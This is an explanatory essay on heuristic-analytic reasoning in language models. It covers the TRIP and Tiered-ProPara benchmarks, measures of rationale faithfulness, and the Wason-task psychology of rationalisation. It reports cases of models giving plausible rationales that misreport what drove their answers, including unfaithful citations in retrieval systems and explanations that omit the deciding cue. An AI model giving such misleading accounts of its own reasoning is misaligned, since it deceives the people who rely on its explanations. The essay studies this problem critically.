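# Heuristic-then-analytic reasoning in language models: deciding first, justifying afterwards, and how far to trust the justification

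## The method and what is claimed for it

Heuristic-analytic reasoning (HAR) is a procedure for making a language model justify its answers. The model first makes the easier, high-level decision, then uses it to work out the detailed justification. Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023) introduced HAR in *From Heuristic to Analytic* for everyday physics problems. They took the name from a psychological theory that people reach many conclusions by fast intuition and rationalise them afterwards by slower deliberation.

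They make two main claims for it. The first is that models following the procedure give more coherent justifications. With prompting alone, the share of fully correct justifications on their main benchmark rose from at most 10.8% to 23.9% for one model. The second is that this gain comes from closer attention to the relevant parts of the text. They conclude that HAR makes a model's reasoning more trustworthy, but that conclusion needs more support, because a justification can be correct in every detail and still misreport why the model answered as it did.

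### How the method works

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to words, typically the words that come next. A pre-trained model has already been trained on a very large amount of web text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts words well. Training can use so much text because nobody has to label it by hand.

*Coherent Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Foundational Language Models* (Storks, 2024) describes the two usual ways developers then adapt the model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a modest set of labelled examples and changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers later found that models did better on complex problems when the prompt led them through a chain of thought,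 meaning step-by-step text that usually comes before the final answer. The idea is to split a hard question into easy steps that lead to the answer.

HAR works the other way around. Zhang and colleagues argue that in everyday physics, the small steps are the hard part. Noticing that a story has gone wrong somewhere is fairly easy, but stating what condition an object was in before and after each action is harder, because it takes background knowledge that people rarely write down and can't be broken into simpler steps. So HAR makes the easy decision first and uses it to narrow the text the model must consider for the hard one. They compare this to how an experienced programmer debugs, first finding the small stretch of code where the bug must be and only then tracing through it line by line.

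The standard example has two stories about a woman called Mary. In both, Mary goes to the fridge and takes out a bowl with a cucumber and a donut in it. In the fourth sentence, she puts the cucumber on the counter in Story A and tosses the donut in the trash in Story B. Both stories end with Mary eating the donut.

Under HAR, the model first decides that Story A is more plausible than Story B. It then identifies the fourth and fifth sentences of Story B as conflicting. Finally, it gives the physical states behind the conflict: the donut is inedible after the fourth sentence but must have been edible before the fifth.

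By a rough count, the early decisions cut the number of relevant labels in the two Mary stories from 1,040 to 100. Each entity in each sentence can have 20 physical attributes, each with a value before the action and a value after it, which makes 40 labels. The stories contain 26 pairings of an entity with a sentence, which gives the 1,040. Once the model has settled on sentences 4 and 5 of Story B, only the after-values for sentence 4 and the before-values for sentence 5 matter.

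Zhang and colleagues built the procedure in two forms. In the fine-tuned form, after each decision a program deletes the text that is no longer relevant, first the other story and then the other sentences, before the model takes the next step. In the prompted form, no text is deleted, but the model sees worked examples that go from story to sentences to states and writes its own output in that order.

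### TRIP and its three scores

The Mary stories come from TRIP, a benchmark that Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) created in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* because they distrusted accuracy as a measure of understanding. They paid crowd workers to write stories of at least five short sentences about concrete household actions, leaving out mental ones such as thinking or liking. Other workers then replaced one sentence to make the story physically impossible. The new sentence had to make sense in isolation, which ruled out lines like "Tom ate the spoon" and required readers to consider the whole story. This produced 675 plausible and 1,472 implausible stories.

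Annotators marked the conflicting sentences and the physical states. They agreed almost perfectly on the sentences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat less on the states (0.79), so the labels are a little less reliable for the states, where HAR is supposed to help most.

Three scores follow from these labels. For each test case $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model chose the right story and 0 if not, let $c_i$ be 1 if it named the right pair of conflicting sentences, and let $p_i$ be 1 if its physical states pass. Over $N$ cases:

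$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i c_i, \qquad \text{verifiability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i c_i p_i$$

Each score adds a requirement to the one before, so accuracy is always at least as high as consistency, and consistency at least as high as verifiability. A model that reasons coherently would have similar scores on all three.

The rule for $p_i$ requires the model to give at least one non-default state for each of the two conflicting sentences, and every non-default state it gives for them must be correct. The default is a label that leaves the attribute out of consideration. Storks and colleagues specify further that these states must be among the effects of the earlier sentence and the preconditions of the later one.

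Here are three invented outputs for the Mary stories, scored by hand.

| Output | Implausible story | Conflicting sentences | States given for the donut | Accurate | Consistent | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 4 and 5 | inedible after 4; edible before 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | B | 4 and 5 | inedible and wet after 4; edible before 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | B | 3 and 5 | edible after 3; edible before 5 | yes | no | no |

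Output 2 fails only because it calls the donut wet, which nothing in the story supports. It would also fail if it dropped "wet" but gave no state for sentence 5. The states in Output 3 are true enough, but they are attached to the wrong sentence and get no credit. Across the three outputs, accuracy is 100%, consistency 67% and verifiability 33%. An output that called Story A implausible would score zero on all three measures, whatever followed.

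The rule favours models that give fewer states. A model that gives one correct state per sentence passes, while a model that gives five correct states and one wrong one fails. The rule also fits some stories better than others. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Tom puts soup in the microwave and later eats the cold soup. The story is implausible, but no state after the first sentence directly contradicts a state before the second, and it is unclear which physical labels should count as the explanation.

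The gap between these scores was very wide at first. When Storks and colleagues trained the language model BERT on all the sub-tasks at once, it chose the right story in 78.3% of validation cases, found the right sentences as well in 2.8%, and got the whole chain right in none. Random guessing scored 11.3% on consistency. They suggested that training on the final choice may have pushed the model towards accidental cues in the wording. Another of their models failed in a milder way in one example. It correctly paired a sentence in which Ann finds that the washing machine is broken with one in which she turns it on, but it gave no physical state for the first, so its output did not include the fact that the machine did not work.

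Newer models have the same problem on other tests. *World Models in Words* (2026) tested seven models that take images as well as text and found that between 18% and 42% of their correct answers came with a physically invalid account of what had happened.

### Tiered-ProPara

Zhang and colleagues made a second benchmark, Tiered-ProPara, by rearranging ProPara, an existing collection of short texts about scientific processes with annotations recording when each entity exists and where it is. The model reads two passages that mention the same entity and has to identify the passage in which the entity turns into something else, the sentence where that happens, and what it becomes. For example, one question asks about carbon dioxide in a passage on breathing and a passage on photosynthesis. The answer is the photosynthesis passage, its fourth sentence (carbon dioxide and energy go to create sugar),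 and sugar.

A program made the pairs by matching passages that mention the same entity, where the entity changes in only one of them. The entity had to be gone after the change, and its product had to appear only afterwards. This gave 496 training, 206 development and 213 test cases.

The scores carry over with small changes. Consistency requires the right passage and the right single sentence, and verifiability also requires the right product. The product is an entity that the passage mentions, so a model that has found the right sentence can often copy the answer from it. The last step in TRIP is different in kind, since no sentence in the Mary stories contains the word "inedible". The same verifiability percentage on the two benchmarks therefore should not be read as equivalent.

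### Coherent, grounded in the text, or true to the process

A rationale is the text or labels that a model gives in support of its answer. Consistency and verifiability measure the rationale's coherence, meaning whether a correct answer comes with correct supporting steps. People who rely on a rationale usually also want it to depend on the passages it cites (context faithfulness) and to report what actually led the model to its answer (process faithfulness). A rationale can have some of these three properties and lack others, in most combinations.

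Suppose a model gives the perfect output for the Mary stories, and somebody then edits Story B so that Mary puts the donut on a plate. If the model still says the donut is inedible after sentence 4, its original rationale was coherent, but its answer did not depend on the sentence it cited. Systems that look up documents and answer with citations often do something similar. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a citation's correctness (the document supports the statement) from its faithfulness (the model relied on the document), and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the figure at about one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia. The settings differ too much for the two figures to show a trend, but in both, the model could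 cite a suitable source that it had not used.

A rationale can also be based on the text and still misreport the cause of the answer. Storks recalls a benchmark in which models had to choose the plausible ending of a story, and the correct endings happened to contain more exclamation marks. A model could pick its ending by the punctuation and then, when asked for reasons, read the story properly and cite the events that make this ending sensible. Each step would be correct, and the rationale would change if the events did, but it would not mention the punctuation that determined the answer. Conversely, a model that chose Story B because the bad story usually comes second, and gave that as its reason, would describe its process accurately but score zero for consistency.

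Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction on which most later work relies. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an unconvincing one would at least have put the judge on guard. They also note that training a system on human-written explanations makes its explanations plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

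Two of their rules for testing faithfulness bear on HAR's scores. The first is that a test should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. The second is that a test should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because wrong answers have causes too and a good method should be able to explain both kinds. Consistency and verifiability break the second rule by design, because they compare the output with annotators' labels and give zero to every wrong answer. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but even a perfect score shows only that the model produced the reasons a careful person would have given. Coherence is therefore much closer to plausibility than to process faithfulness.

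Zhang and colleagues use "faithful attention" in yet another sense, to mean that the model's internal attention weights fall on the passages that the annotators marked as relevant. This could be evidence of context faithfulness, but it does not show what decided the choice of story.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Researchers still have no agreed scale. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the field relies on several indirect tests whose results can differ between tasks and models.

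### The argument from order

An obvious objection to HAR is that the rationale is an afterthought and cannot reveal why the model answered as it did. Language models produce text from left to right, and each word depends only on what comes before it. If the model chooses Story B first and comments on the donut second, those comments did not exist when it made the choice, so they could not have influenced it.

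A rationale written after the answer cannot have caused it, but it can still explain it faithfully. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes causal from explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, so a rationale under HAR, which comes after the answer, does not qualify. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model decided, and researchers can test for it in explanations written afterwards. The answer had some cause in the prompt and in the model's processing of it, and a later rationale can still report that cause correctly. For example, if the word "trash" led the model to favour Story B, a rationale that cites the trash is correct about the cause.

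Their experiments demonstrate this on a small scale. They inserted random words into questions, measured how far the model's probabilities moved, and checked whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one case Llama 2 70B, answering before explaining, had to say whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage supported, contradicted or left undecided the claim that the horses were scrawny. It chose undecided, with 75% probability. When they inserted "joyous" before "horses", it switched to contradiction, with 94% probability, and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The explanation is absurd as reasoning, but it correctly identifies what changed the answer.

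In another case, the same model had to choose which sentence defied common sense, one about a fish running through a forest or one about a fox doing so. It chose the fish with 99.5% confidence. Changing "forest" to "singing forest" in the fox sentence lowered that confidence to 70%. The model's explanation was then that fish cannot run, which is sensible but doesn't mention the added word that had lowered its confidence.

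A rationale written after the answer can accurately describe how the model reached it, but is not guaranteed to. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) gives the general reason. The model writes the explanation in a new round of processing, and features of the input that played no role in the answer may influence the explanation.

A model may have nearly settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning, so putting the explanation first does not remove the difficulty. Siegel and colleagues tried both orders and scored each by the correlation between how much an inserted word affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For Llama 2 70B, answering first scored higher on the task that included the horses (0.41 against 0.30), and explaining first scored higher on the task that included the fish (0.24 against 0.17). *Verbosity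 Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) likewise found no gain in faithfulness from explaining first, and suggests that the models may not have needed to reason in advance to do those tasks. Order should matter more on problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, because the answer then depends on those steps.

More recent models give some reason for optimism about explanations in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) varied the order at random across 18 models and tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for every model, although roughly 5% to 15% of them were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong.

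The objection applies more strongly to the fine-tuned form of HAR than to the prompted form. In the prompted form, both stories are still in the model's context when it gets to the donut, and its processing of them remains available to the later steps, so whatever drove the choice could in principle shape the rationale. The fine-tuned form deletes Story A as soon as the model has rejected Story B. If something in Story A drove that choice, the rationale can include it only if it also appears in the remaining text.

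In both forms the decision steers the rationale, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot correct an earlier mistake. A model that wrongly judges Story A implausible must then find two conflicting sentences in a story that has none, and physical states to match. The benchmark marks such an answer wrong on all three metrics. But the answer has the same form as a correct one, with a verdict, two cited sentences and a pair of physical states, so a user without the annotators' labels cannot tell from its form that it is wrong.

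## What psychology says about justifying a quick decision

People can also give a well-formed justification for a wrong answer, as psychologists demonstrated in experiments in the 1970s. The reasons participants gave were apparently not what had led them to their choices. Zhang and colleagues cite these experiments among the inspirations for HAR.

### Four cards and a rule

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants read the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other" and must say which cards they would have to turn over to find out whether it is true.

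The answer is A and 7. Only an A paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule, and only these two cards could turn out to be such a pair. Turning the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 behind them. Fewer than one person in ten gets this right, according to *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* (Lucas, 2007). Most people choose A and 3, or A alone.

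Wason first thought that people were trying to confirm the rule. His former student Jonathan Evans and Lynch tested this in 1973 by adding "not" to the rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an A on one side does not have a 3 on the other. Someone looking for confirmation should now choose the 7, since an A with a 7 behind it fits the rule. People still chose the cards that the rule mentioned. Psychologists call this matching bias.

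| Card | If A, then 3 | If A, then not 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | turn | turn |
| D | leave | leave |
| 3 | leave | turn |
| 7 | turn | leave |
| Choosing A and 3 is | wrong | right |

Evans thinks this happens because "not" doesn't change what a sentence is about. "Today I did not go shopping" is still about shopping, and a rule that includes "not a 3" still makes people think of 3s. Matching gives the wrong answer for the original rule but the right answer for the negative one, as the last row of the table shows.

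### Reasons that did not produce the choice

Wason and Evans used this in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1974). They gave people both rules and asked them to justify their choices. Lucas reports that people made the same choices for both rules but justified them differently. They talked about disproving the negative rule, as a logician would recommend, but about proving the original one.

If people had chosen the 3 under the negative rule because they understood that testing a rule means looking for counterexamples, they should also have chosen the 7 under the original rule, but they did not. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious tendency to match produced the choices in both cases, and that people then found a justification to suit each rule.

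Suppose somebody chooses the 3 under the negative rule and explains that an A on the back would disprove the rule. The choice and the reason are both correct, so the answer is coherent. The explanation also depends on the text, since people explained themselves differently when the word "not" was missing, and their explanations followed the rule more closely than their choices did. The explanation would therefore get full marks on a score built like TRIP's. But if Wason and Evans were right about matching, it misreports why the person chose the card.

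In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, Evans and Wason (1976) asked people to justify solutions they had not chosen themselves. They gave each group a different solution to a reasoning problem and told them it was correct. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and they were generally very confident in those reasons.

We know where the answer came from because the experimenters supplied it. The participants were explaining why an answer was correct, and nobody asked them how they had reached it, so they did not misreport anything. The experiment shows that people can easily justify an answer, right or wrong, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which it is. A model under HAR is in a similar position once it has written down its choice of story.

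The 1974 result bears more directly on process faithfulness, but it relies on an inference from two sets of answers, and people gave their reasons when asked. Psychologists disagree about how far to trust such reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have no awareness of the processes that determine their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports, but mainly those given while thinking aloud during a task. They held that even these contain only the products of thought, such as an intermediate conclusion, because people have no access to the process that retrieved or recognised it. A person whose attention went to the 3 because the rule mentioned it could therefore think aloud honestly without reporting why they focused on it.

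### Evans's theory and the part that HAR copies

Evans turned these findings into the heuristic-analytic theory, which he set out in 1984 and revised several times. In the original version, a fast, unconscious heuristic process picks out what seems relevant, and a slower, conscious analytic process then draws an inference from that selection. Mistakes can start in the heuristic stage if it leaves out something logically relevant, such as the 7, or lets in something logically irrelevant.

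In 1996 Evans and his colleague David Over went further, proposing that the heuristic process can produce a choice directly and that people doing the selection task spend their thinking time rationalising cards they have already settled on. Evans's 2006 revision gave the analytic process a larger role. In this version, people consider one possibility at a time, usually the one that seems most plausible in the context, and keep it unless they find good reason to give it up. This explains the 1974 result. The instructions ask whether the rule is true or false, so a reason that would prove it and a reason that would disprove it both seem good enough, and people nearly always keep their quick choice.

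The slow process can therefore either correct the quick answer or justify it. Popular accounts of fast and slow thinking usually stress correction, although Wason and Evans began with justification. Both happen outside the laboratory. Physics students, for instance, often apply a principle they know when it supports their first impression but fail to apply it when it would refute that impression.

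If people doing the selection task think only to justify their first choice rather than correct it, they should spend more time on the cards they choose than on the cards they reject. Evans found this pattern in 1996 by asking people to point a computer mouse at the card they were considering. Roberts objected that the pointing itself could produce the pattern, so Lucas tracked eye movements instead, in experiments with about 30 people each. The difference appeared again, though it was always small. In further experiments, people thinking aloud also said more about the cards they chose, including what might be on the back.

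Those results fit rationalisation, but they do not rule out real reasoning about the cards. Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, found better evidence by reanalysing data from an earlier eye-tracking study. People looked for about equally long at the cards that matching bias favours, but how often they chose those cards depended strongly on whether logic required them. Attention was necessary for a choice but did not determine it. Evans and Ball concluded that reasoning does affect what people choose, which was a considerable change from Evans's position in 1996. Some of the reasons people give on this task may well be among the real causes of their choices.

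HAR includes the selection and justification steps from the psychological account, but not the correction step. Zhang and colleagues treat choosing the story and choosing the sentences as heuristic steps, and identifying the physical states as the analytic step. A person who tried to explain why the donut was inedible, and found no reason to think so, could go back and choose the other story, but HAR has no step for doing this.

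Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that linking the two processes strengthens a model's reasoning, as it does in humans. The founding experiments poorly support the claim about humans. The justifications in them did not improve people's choices, and in 1976 people justified wrong solutions as well as right ones. Where Evans and Ball found that slow thinking affected choices, people used it to decide which cards to accept, which is closer to the role that HAR omits.

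The theory gives some reason to hope for coherence. A person who has already picked out the right part of a problem has less to search through and can often find a good reason for the answer. Quick judgements can also be very good when the content is familiar. In a 1972 version of the selection task by Johnson-Laird and colleagues, people imagined they were postal workers checking that every sealed letter had a 50-lire stamp. Most correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a cheaper stamp. Evans's explanation is that knowledge of such situations makes the possible violation seem relevant straight away. Everyday physics is familiar in the same way, at least to people, so a quick decision about which story went wrong could be a sound place to start.

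The experiments suggest that people can give a correct and relevant reason that did not cause their choice. HAR's resemblance to human thinking is therefore not evidence of process faithfulness, that is, that its rationales describe how the model decided.

### The dispute over two kinds of thinking

Evans's theory belongs to a wider family known as dual-process theory. In *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, Evans traces the family's beginnings in the study of reasoning to Wason's tasks. In the psychologist Keith Stanovich's version, System 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious. System 2 is slow and conscious, relies on working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once), and works better in people with higher measured intelligence.

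In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul questioned whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence shows that two systems exist. The features listed for each system are supposed to occur together. If some thinking is fast but conscious, or effortful even though the thinker is unaware of what caused it, then sorting thinking into two systems explains little. Some critics prefer a single system whose operations vary by degree.

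Evans and Stanovich (2013) answered the critics in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They accepted that some of the objections succeed against some theories, but complained that critics treat a varied group of theories as one. Their own version needs far fewer features. Fast processes give a default response, and slow processes may step in. The slow processes are distinguished by supporting thinking about hypothetical situations and making heavy demands on working memory. Other features, including speed, are typical but not required. *A Case Study* (2013), a commentary on their article, points out that dual-process theories have changed as the evidence has changed. That is to their credit as science, but it also makes the general idea hard to refute.

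HAR depends only on the weaker claim that a quick judgement can guide a later justification, not on how this dispute is resolved. The 1974 and 1976 results hold however many systems the mind has.

Oaksford and Chater raise a different challenge, arguing that matching may not be a mistake because people choose cards to reduce their uncertainty about the rule. If As and 3s are both rare, turning over the 3 can be more informative than turning over the 7, which makes the usual choice sensible. Their account has trouble explaining why matching bias disappears when the cards themselves carry negatives, such as "not 3" in place of 7. Evans can explain this easily, because every card then mentions a letter or number from the rule. Lucas found Oaksford and Chater's theory convincing for what people said while thinking aloud, but judged that Evans's theory fitted the full set of experiments best.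 Even if Oaksford and Chater are right, the 1974 participants explained their choices inaccurately, because they talked about proving and disproving the rule and said nothing about how informative each card would be.

Wim De Neys disputes a different part of the standard picture, the assumption that correct answers to hard problems must come from slow thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* he argues that people also have logical intuitions. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer once under time pressure, often while holding something else in memory, and then again with time to think. Many people whose final answer is correct gave the same answer the first time. Correct answers took longer in earlier studies, which seemed to be evidence of slow thinking, but people who answered slowly may have had the correct answer in mind from the start.

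This is the most encouraging of the objections for HAR. If quick answers are often right, much of slow thinking consists of justifying them, and a method that only justifies its quick answers loses less than it would on the older view. But people with sound intuitions may be no better at explaining where those intuitions came from.

Mercier and Sperber, in their work on intuitive and reflective inference, argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. It is therefore unsurprising that someone would reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards. The audience provides a check that a lone reasoner lacks. Their theory suggests that HAR's rationales could be useful as arguments for a reader to test against the story. It also implies that such rationales serve to persuade, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned about explanations that persuade without being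 faithful.

### From people to language models

Researchers disagree on which kind of thinking a language model resembles. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one piece of text after another and can reason in steps. He reserves the System 1 label for models that go straight from an input to a decision. Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of process inside a single language model. In the prompted form of HAR, the same network, with the same weights, writes both the verdict and the physical states, so "heuristic" and "analytic" describe sub-tasks rather than two mechanisms.

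People and language models also differ in why narrowing attention might help. Evans and Over argued that people must narrow their attention because conscious thought can handle very little at a time. A language model can process both short Mary stories in full at every step. If narrowing helps a model, it is probably for another reason, such as having fewer irrelevant sentences to confuse with the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues' results could therefore be sound even if the model works nothing like a person.

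Evidence that people rationalise does not prove that models do. Finding out requires experimenting on models or measuring their internal activity. The old experimental designs are useful here even if the theory is not. Researchers can keep a model's answer constant while they change the rule it must explain, or give it an answer it did not choose and ask for reasons. They can also change one word of a question and ask the same model again with no memory of the first attempt, which Wason and Evans could not do with people.

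## Fine-tuning a model to decide first and justify afterwards

The fine-tuned form of HAR, in which a program deletes text after each decision, is the stricter of its two forms. On TRIP, 41.1% of its answers were fully correct, which Zhang and colleagues reported as the best result so far. But the earlier systems they compared it with also differ from it in other ways, so only part of the improvement comes from HAR.

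### The model underneath

They started from CGLI (Coalescing Global and Local Information), a model that Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding*. CGLI reads a story many times, once for each pairing of an entity with a sentence. For the donut and sentence 4, it reads a short question about the donut followed by the whole story, with every word tagged as past, current or future relative to that sentence. The language model RoBERTa turns this into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the donut at that point in the story.

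Separate output layers then turn the vectors into answers. One averages the vectors for all the sentences and predicts whether the story is plausible. Another joins the vectors two at a time and scores every pair of sentences (ten pairs in a five-sentence story). The rest predict the physical attributes before and after each sentence.

The layer that scores pairs makes a large difference to consistency. An earlier RoBERTa-based system by Storks and colleagues classified each sentence separately. In 47.6% of test cases it marked more or fewer than two sentences as conflicting, which scores zero. CGLI always selects exactly one pair, and without HAR it reached 77.3% consistency, against 19.1% for the earlier system. Ma and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the separate output layers and to giving CGLI the whole story at every step.

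### Deleting what the model has ruled out

Zhang and colleagues first changed CGLI to read both stories together and called the result FCGLI, for Focused CGLI. Its input is the name of an entity followed by the two stories. It has one output layer for choosing the story, one for choosing the sentences, and one for the physical states or, in Tiered-ProPara, for what the entity turns into. Training reduces the sum of three losses:

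$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{story}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sentence}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$$

Each loss is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Giving the right story a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, and giving it 0.1 adds about 2.30. A state label in TRIP has four parts: the entity, the attribute, its value after the earlier sentence and its value before the later one. The state loss is an average of four losses.

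FCGLI makes its predictions jointly, and none of them depends on another. FCGLI-HAR makes them in order and deletes text in between.

In the carbon dioxide question from Tiered-ProPara, for example, the model first reads "carbon dioxide" with both passages and picks the one on photosynthesis, so the program deletes the passage on breathing. The deleted passage contains a sentence about carbon dioxide being removed, which a model could mistake for the one it needs. The model then reads the photosynthesis passage alone and picks the fourth sentence rather than the first, where carbon dioxide only enters the leaves. The program deletes every other sentence, including the fifth, which mentions oxygen, a tempting wrong answer. In the last step, the model reads only that carbon dioxide and energy from ATP are used to make sugar, and it answers "sugar".

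The program makes the same deletions during training, based on the model's own predictions. The later layers therefore train on the kind of shortened text they will get in use. But many predictions are wrong early in training, so those layers must sometimes learn from text that no longer contains the evidence.

### The results

Zhang and colleagues also compared their models with the Breakpoint Transformer from *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (Richardson, Tamari and colleagues, 2022). This model puts a marker after each sentence and predicts whether statements such as "the radio is in pieces" are true, false or unknown at that point.

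The scores below are percentages. The last column is verifiability divided by consistency, which is the share of cases with the right sentences that also had the right final step.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Final step right, given right sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | RoBERTa | 72.9 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 48 |
| TRIP | CGLI | 94.1 | 77.3 | 28.0 | 36 |
| TRIP | Breakpoint Transformer | 80.6 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 60 |
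| TRIP | FCGLI | 93.7 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 51 |
| TRIP | FCGLI-HAR | 94.3 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 55 |
| Tiered-ProPara | FCGLI | 94.5 | 56.7 | 36.2 | 64 |
| Tiered-ProPara | FCGLI-HAR | 95.1 | 83.6 | 57.4 | 69 |

The fairest test of HAR is the comparison between FCGLI and FCGLI-HAR. With HAR, consistency and verifiability rose on both benchmarks, more so on Tiered-ProPara. Accuracy hardly changed, since both models chose the right story more than 93% of the time. Choosing the story is easy for a fine-tuned model. Storks reports accuracy of up to 97% for RoBERTa when it was trained only on this task.

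The scores for FCGLI and FCGLI-HAR are averages of three training runs. Zhang and colleagues checked the gains with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. All four gains in consistency and verifiability were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The test does not measure how much the gains vary between training runs, and the paper gives no range for the averages. Ma and colleagues gave a range for CGLI's verifiability, 28.0 plus or minus 2.5, so a gain of 7.3 points on TRIP is probably too large to come from chance variation between runs. FCGLI-HAR also converged one or two passes through the training data sooner than FCGLI.

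Later scores on similar tests are hard to compare with these. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on about 100 multiple-choice questions made from TRIP, but did not score the sentences or the states. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) scored all three levels, on Italian stories modelled on TRIP and on Basque translations of them. Their best prompted model reached 86.0% accuracy, 60.3% consistency and 40.2% verifiability in Italian, and its verifiability fell to 30.5% in standard Basque. The Italian verifiability score is close to HAR's 41.1%, but their models judged one story at a time, read simpler sentences and chose from 14 kinds of physical state instead of 20. The large gap between accuracy and verifiability remains, at least in open models of up to 70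 billion parameters.

### How much of the gain belongs to HAR

FCGLI-HAR's verifiability on TRIP is 13.1 points higher than CGLI's, but FCGLI gained 5.8 of those points without deleting anything. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues removed every physical state from the training labels except those that cause the conflict, while CGLI learned to predict 20 attributes for every entity. They did not change the test labels, but TRIP's scoring favours models that name fewer states, so this training helps whatever order the model works in. When the models found the right sentences, CGLI got the states right 36% of the time and FCGLI 51%.

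Reading both stories together may have lowered consistency. CGLI, which reads one story at a time, has the highest consistency of the five models on TRIP, and FCGLI, which reads both together, is 11.1 points lower. FCGLI-HAR deletes one story before it chooses the sentences, so it too is reading a single story by then, and it recovers most of the loss without quite matching CGLI. Deletion may therefore help on TRIP partly by undoing a problem that the two-story input created. The comparison can't settle this, because FCGLI also differs from CGLI in its labels and training settings. Testing a version that deleted the rejected story but kept all the sentences of the other one would help settle it, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

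Most of HAR's own gain comes from finding the right sentences more often. If FCGLI-HAR had chosen sentences as well as it did but had been no better than FCGLI at the final step, its verifiability would have been about 38.5% on TRIP and 53.4% on Tiered-ProPara. By this estimate, better choice of sentences explains 4.7 of the 7.3 points gained on TRIP and 17.2 of the 21.2 on Tiered-ProPara.

The argument for HAR was that easy decisions would help with the hard final step. They do seem to help, but less than the headline figures suggest. The estimate may slightly understate HAR's benefit, since the extra cases in which it found the right sentences could be harder to explain.

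### Explicit and implicit conflicts

The final step went much better on some stories than on others. Zhang and colleagues call a conflict explicit when a state after one sentence contradicts a state that a later sentence requires, as with Mary's donut. They call it implicit when the story defies common sense without such a contradiction, as with Tom's cold soup. Judging by the overall scores, slightly more than half of the test cases are explicit.

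| Conflict | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | FCGLI | 98.3 | 81.1 | 56.7 |
| Explicit | FCGLI-HAR | 98.7 | 89.4 | 68.9 |
| Implicit | FCGLI | 88.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Implicit | FCGLI-HAR | 89.5 | 60.3 | 11.3 |

HAR improved the choice of sentences by a similar amount for explicit and implicit conflicts. But verifiability rose by 12.2 points for explicit conflicts and only 2.0 for implicit ones. When the models chose the right sentences, HAR raised the share with correct states from 70% to 77% for explicit conflicts, while the share for implicit conflicts stayed at about 19%.

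The models scored low on implicit conflicts partly because Zhang and colleagues switched off the state loss for those stories so that the models would focus on explicit conflicts. Neither model had any direct practice at explaining an implicit conflict, so the small gain is weak evidence about what deletion could achieve there. The explicit cases are a better test of HAR's central idea, and on those it helped with the physical states as well as the sentences.

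### Deleting the wrong text

Because HAR cannot revise a decision, one mistake can lead to others, which Zhang and colleagues call cascading errors. The fine-tuned form also removes the text the model did not select, so if the model picks the passage on breathing, later steps cannot use the sentence about sugar. FCGLI-HAR reached the final step with the wrong story or the wrong sentences in about 25% of TRIP cases and 16% of Tiered-ProPara cases.

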